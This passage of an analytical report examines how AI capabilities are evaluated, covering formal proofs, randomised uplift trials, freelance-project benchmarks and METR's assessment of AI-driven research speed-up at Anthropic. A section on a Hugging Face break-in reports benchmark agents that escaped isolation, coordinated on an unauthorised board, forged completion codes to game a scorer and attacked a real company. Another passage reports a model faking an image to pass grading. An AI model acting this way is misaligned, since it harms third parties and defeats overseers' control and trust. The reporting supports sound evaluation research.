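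Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For instance, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest estimate in the code requires five and rests on a different calculation. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code therefore shows that the system solved the problem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check it in the ordinary way.

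### The 722 manuscripts

A proof in Lean is also weak evidence of how reliable the same system is elsewhere. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had expanded this kind of evaluation after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, measured in ChatGPT Pro thinking time.

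The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, and it also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mowshowitz notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean code, so more than half have no computer check.

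The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure does not estimate the error rate because nobody had checked all the others. The clean record of the Lean-checked results does not show how reliable the rest are either. A flawed proof cannot pass Lean unless someone repairs it, so the remaining errors should be concentrated among the manuscripts without Lean code. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

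A random sample would give a better estimate. If mathematicians picked 60 of the unformalised manuscripts at random, checked each one fully and found no errors, they could use the rule of three to put the error rate below about 5%. Even this would take a lot of expert time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof.

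The release also shows why evaluators need the number of attempts. If each family answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly one problem in eleven. That is remarkable for open research problems, but a mathematician who gives the model a new problem should not expect a solution. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. They would show which kinds of mathematics are difficult for the model.

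### Questions with sealed answers

Eight months earlier, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had tried to test research ability under tighter conditions. In *First Proof*, these mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but had never published them, so the models could not have seen them in training. They posted the answers encrypted, let anyone work on the questions for a week, and then released the solutions.

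This prevented leaks, but the organisers did not control how people used the models. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. It also passed work back and forth between its model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. A correct proof produced this way shows what the model can do with that help, but not how often it would succeed alone.

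*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) calls the first round an informal experiment and describes a more formal benchmark that followed between March and June. This time the organisers ran the tests and graded the answers themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams had built around publicly available models.

Sealed questions still depend on examiners who can solve the problems first, and few such questions exist. A system that solved five on a set of ten could have a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. Graders also have to understand proofs that differ from their own, unless the system supplies them in Lean.

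### Checks that need no better examiner

Outside mathematics, some work allows a comparison with something other than an expert's opinion.

| Check | What decides the result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Rebuilt program | It gives the same output as the original | Inputs that nobody tried |
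| Consistency | The answers do not contradict each other | Whether they are all wrong |
| Forecast | The event happens or does not | Skill on other kinds of question |

When an agent rebuilds an existing program, as in the MirrorCode tasks, evaluators can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs without understanding either version. The original serves as an answer key for as many inputs as they can run, but, as Dijkstra warned about testing, matching outputs don't rule out errors on the inputs they haven't tried. The comparison also doesn't show whether the new code is easy to maintain, and the new version has to reproduce the original's faults to match its outputs.

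Consistency checks can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. An evaluator can ask the same question in two ways, or ask for the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't, which must add up to 100%. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. So if a model's answers contradict each other in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing different models also misses any mistakes they share.

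Forecasts can be graded once the outcome is known. A common scoring rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 90% receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 60% receives 0.16 or 0.36. On average, forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. The answers cannot leak into training data before the event, but evaluators have to wait for them, so a forecast about the next decade would be useless for deciding whether to release a model this year.

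Much professional work has none of these checks. *EuroExec* (2026) tests models on the kinds of decisions European executives make, and human experts grade the answers. The paper acknowledges that a second panel would produce different results. Adding newer models also becomes harder over time, because the organisers lose access to the original experts. One leading model, tried as a judge, showed the biases that earlier work had described.

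Legal strategy, policy advice and the choice of which research to pursue raise the same difficulty. Even in mathematics, Lean can check a proof but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Evaluators can check parts of such work, such as the arithmetic in a business plan or the sources in a legal brief, but the parts may all be correct and the advice still bad. Waiting for the outcome helps less than it does with forecasts, because a company that follows a model's advice never sees what would have happened otherwise.

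## Trials with people and observation of real use

A model can be very good at a task and still make little difference to the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written medical cases. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without access scored 74%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve without it. A benchmark cannot measure uplift because it leaves out the people. Comparing users with non-users does not measure it well either, since people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated.

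In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI. The two groups then differ in skill and motivation only by luck, which matters less as the groups get larger. The group without the AI shows, on average, how the other group would have done without it, so the difference between their average results is a fair estimate of the uplift.

### Developers who felt faster

METR ran one of the best-known trials of this kind in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The researchers asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

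Randomising tasks instead of people gave the researchers 246 observations from only 16 developers. Defining the tasks before randomising them also mattered, because AI can increase other measures of output without more work getting done. The developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

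Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers said that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without), and the trial relied on the times they reported. But a developer can time a task only as it was done, with or without AI, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Self-reports of uplift are therefore much less reliable than self-reports of time, and this applies to the 50% productivity boost that O'Reilly says Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey.

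The slowdown is now a historical result. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old.

### When developers will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

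METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

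Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so the true saving is 38%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, but it rests partly on what developers told METR, and the first trial had shown that such impressions can be very wrong. The recorded times had also become less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while their agents ran.

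METR might get fewer refusals if it paid developers more for a shorter, more intensive experiment. It could also randomise by developer, so that each one uses AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to take part. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect.

METR avoided the problem in its November 2026 pilot by giving every participant AI, either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. This design can show how much more one model helps than the other, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

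### Novices in a biology laboratory

Evaluators can still compare people using AI with people working without it when the work is new to the participants. They need this comparison to find out whether AI would let beginners do dangerous biology that they could not do with the internet alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged their samples without knowing which group had produced them.

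Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the result is weaker evidence against uplift than it may seem.

At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have found nothing 64% of the time if AI had doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67, so an evaluator who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of 40% after a null result. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability would fall to 22%.

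Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of the group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

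AI seems to help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 among the models in the computer-based study. The laboratory group had access to all three, so the difference between the two studies' results probably comes more from the type of work than from the models.

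Laboratory work requires physical skill, and beginners may not notice when a model is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Using AI therefore does not always make people overrate it, so it is hard to correct self-reports by a fixed amount.

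Smaller trials are faster. Before releasing its Beam model in November 2026, the developer Reflection tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, an existing model. Comparing the two models helps estimate how much the release would add to existing risk. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

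### What strong evidence costs

Much stronger evidence exists for some narrow uses of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

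Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Sánchez reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that one screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next was due. The researchers had decided in advance that AI must not raise this rate by more than 20%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit. The trial therefore established that AI did not raise the rate much, but not that AI lowered it.

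The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, those rates mean that roughly 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it had interval cancers. A trial of 10,000 women would have produced about 17 interval cancers in total, too few to tell whether AI had met the 20% limit.

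The trial also took nearly five years from its start to publication. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then waited up to two years for interval cancers to appear before publishing the result in January 2026. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take even longer.

### Real projects that clients paid for

Employers may also want to know what work an AI system can do alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The organisers bought most of the projects from freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

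An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the early work failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

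In October 2025, the best agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Better elicitation explains part of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. But Anthropic's table also shows a rise from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The margin of error on that difference is only about 8 points, so the models have clearly become much better at this work.

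These scores can differ greatly from exam scores. Fable 5.1 had already scored 65.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools when it could complete only 17.9% of the freelance projects. An exam question usually requires one answer, while a client may reject a whole project because of one bad file. In the early tests, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

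Suppose a project has ten independent requirements and the client insists on all of them. An agent that meets each requirement 84% of the time will complete 17% of such projects. If it improves to 91.5% on each requirement, it will complete 41%. Modest progress on each requirement can therefore produce a sudden rise in the number of finished projects.

Scores that give partial credit can also make a system seem closer to replacing a worker than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch AI later tested six models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

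Results from the index also cast doubt on the use of time horizons outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled professional would transcribe quickly.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that require talking to a client, working in a team or waiting to see results. It also does not measure uplift, since no person works with the agent.

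Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge. The center adjusted the judge to match the human scores of four earlier systems, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice that it did not match the picture.

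### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unplanned events sometimes provide the best evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer security benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had set up without permission, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

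This proved that the agents could escape their isolation and organise an attack on a real company, and that under some conditions they would. One such case is enough to refute a claim that the isolation was secure.

But the incident does not show how often agents would behave this way. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiment. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and ordinary users might give agents such tasks more or less often.

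The agents also influenced one another, so they were not independent trials. If the correlation between agents on the board was 0.5, the correction for related test prompts would reduce 1,200 agents to the equivalent of about two independent ones. For estimating a rate, it makes more sense to count the whole event as one observation.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They used these to reconstruct how the attack developed and why the agents probably took part.

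The agents found a way to generate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks, and the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says they did so within four hours. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

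The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose what the researchers could examine, and left out earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems and its plans to prevent a repeat. The data also lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. The researchers had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the records, and they describe these as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised actions, though only on a small scale.

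OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. But METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgements about editing.

The researchers could not establish what in the agents' training had caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Investigators can also test possible causes by replaying an incident with some of the facts changed, as AISI did after its own test went wrong.

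### How the designs compare

Each of these designs gives up something that another provides.

| Design | Evidence about cause | Realism | Speed | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trials | Good at first, weaker once people held back tasks | Real tasks in real projects | Months | 16 developers, then 57 |
| Biology trial | Good, but with few successes | Real laboratory, simplified tasks | About eight months from start to publication | 153 novices |
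| Mammography trial | Strong | Ordinary screening | Nearly five years | About 106,000 women |
| Remote Labor Index | None about uplift | Real projects, no contact with clients | Slowed by human grading | 240 projects |
| Hugging Face investigation | Suggestive | Real attack during a test | Weeks | One incident |

A trial's result applies to the system that people used, and developers may replace that system before the researchers publish. In the biology trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so it did not use a fixed set of models. The researchers published 180 days after the last session. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about 2.6-fold by then.

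Medical software changes more slowly, but the Swedish trial has the same problem. It used version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 past screenings from Norway. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. But it also gave that score to 31.4% of the radiologists' false alarms, up from 25.2%. A clinic using the new version therefore cannot assume it will get exactly the trial's results.

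Null results tend to go out of date sooner than positive ones, because a more capable model will probably still help people where its predecessor did, and may also help them a lot where its predecessor made little difference. The finding that novices gained little from AI in 2025 is therefore weak reassurance about the models of late 2026.

Researchers could run a quick test alongside a slow trial, work out how well the test predicts uplift, and then give only the test to newer models. But that relationship may change as models improve. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index matched people's verdicts on the older systems overall, then overestimated the next two models' success rates by a factor of two to three.

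## Combining the evidence into a judgement

AI developers usually have to decide whether to release a model, and how closely to guard it, before any slow trial can produce results and after many benchmarks have saturated. Several leading companies have published plans that set out in advance how they will decide. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that these plans start from tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards will apply. The company promises to hold back any model that reaches the threshold until those safeguards are in place.

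### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Someone then has to argue which side of the threshold a model is on. In a safety case, the developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, gives evidence for each, and says which models and uses the argument covers. Anthropic argued along these lines in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible" and that this assessment would hold for later models within a stated scope. A critic could accept the evidence about Opus 4 and still reject the claim about later models.

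The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. A developer who can show this does not have to show that the model is well behaved or that its safeguards work. The usual method is to pick a task that is easier than causing the harm and show that the model fails it.

Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would pass such a test 99% of the time, while a model without it would pass 5% of the time. An evaluator who starts with a 20% probability that a model has the ability should lower it to about 0.3% if the model fails. A few years later, models without the ability have improved and pass the same test 90% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, which raises the evaluator's probability from 20% to about 22%. The pass is very weak evidence of danger, but the developer no longer has a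 fail as evidence of safety. It must find a harder test, or assume that the model has the ability and rely on safeguards.

### How "ruled out" became "plausible"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had "ruled out" that the model needed its fourth level of safeguards. But Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the third level, because evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". Anthropic therefore applied safeguards against a danger it had not demonstrated.

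Obsolete objected that the threshold Anthropic claimed to be below had become vaguer. In 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level, including tests that would give early warning, by the time it reached the third. Its May 2025 policy had general thresholds for that level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated.

The evidence about AI research ran out next. *wunan's Shortform* quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who complained in late 2025 that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation and so gave "very little evidence ruling out" a dramatic acceleration. Wijk also suspected that staff were exaggerating how much AI helped them, so his complaint was about missing evidence of safety.

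In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic similarly said that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" and that it had become less confident in its assessment. It still maintained publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

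The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had made it a threshold in its July 2026 policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. By the time it crosses this threshold, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

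### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No benchmark directly measures how much AI is speeding up a company's research. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate this speedup from several kinds of evidence. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to the assessment, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and counts of code. METR also held about 15 interviews and saw the results of staff surveys. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

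The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because it includes three internal models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate made before those models were available was about 1.7 times.

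The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far past its threshold. This illustrates the objection that the Epoch index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions.

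METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered for the difference. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. If other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, 1.4 may understate it.

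It is also unclear how much of the rise was a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with help from Claude Opus 5.5. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data well, but a jump alone did not. This matters for forecasts because a steeper trend would continue, while a jump might not happen again.

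### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This conclusion rests on company records and is among the firmer findings, but it rules out only one explanation. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

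METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed on the share. The public cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Staff polls point the same way but are weak evidence of the effect's size. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Staff gave these answers as emoji reactions in a chat program. METR treated them as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its earlier trial, where developers felt faster but worked more slowly.

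Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the work as a whole could be going only about twice as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, because people still had to wait for training runs, the whole would go 1.85 times as fast.

Counts of code raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed. Kwa's conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and depends on an economic model of how code contributes to research. If research output grew with the square root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code would give 2.8 times the research,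 but if it grew with the cube root, the same increase would give exactly twice.

| Question | METR's answer | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are index scores rising? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured, after choosing a scale and which models to include |
| Did training compute grow faster and cause this? | No | Inferred from company records |
| How much faster is progress on well-specified tasks? | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Judged by most of the team, with some disagreement |
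| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Judged, with substantial uncertainty |
| Will something stop it within a year? | No significant bottleneck found | Judged; the team changed its mind several times |

The headline figure of "about twice" is therefore a judgement, although it is close to the measured 1.9. METR was right to give it a wider range than the index alone would suggest. Several kinds of evidence indicate that progress has sped up, but they are not independent. The company supplied all of them, and its researchers knew how the new models were scoring when they described their own productivity. Two pieces of evidence that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9 if they are independent, but only 3 if one repeats the other.

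METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. It may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or to the chance that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It also says the index favours tasks with checkable answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Naam, whose data on real work came from OpenAI and Google, complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

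Forecasters have already used the 80% figure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. One can get this figure by raising the overall acceleration, 2, to the power of AI's share, 0.8. If AI's share were 50%, the result would be 1.4, and if the share were 80% but the overall acceleration were 1.3, it would be about 1.2. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their reasoning may be sound, but it depends mainly on a number that METR offered as a guess.

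### Checking the company's own reports

METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

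METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had since found that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. The lack of public reports is the weaker reason, since a company might not announce such a thing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so outsiders could not have checked it, even though METR had no particular redactions to comment on.

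METR reviewed the August report during its eleven weeks at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

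In early November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company planned to report within weeks on where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

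Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but does not follow from METR's estimate alone, because METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would be only about 1.6 times by the policy's measure. The difference may matter little, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

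### Redactions and access

Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

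In the statement ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That would worsen the risks that worried METR.

This reason is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, instructions for speeding it up are dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell which passages the company removed for safety and which for business.

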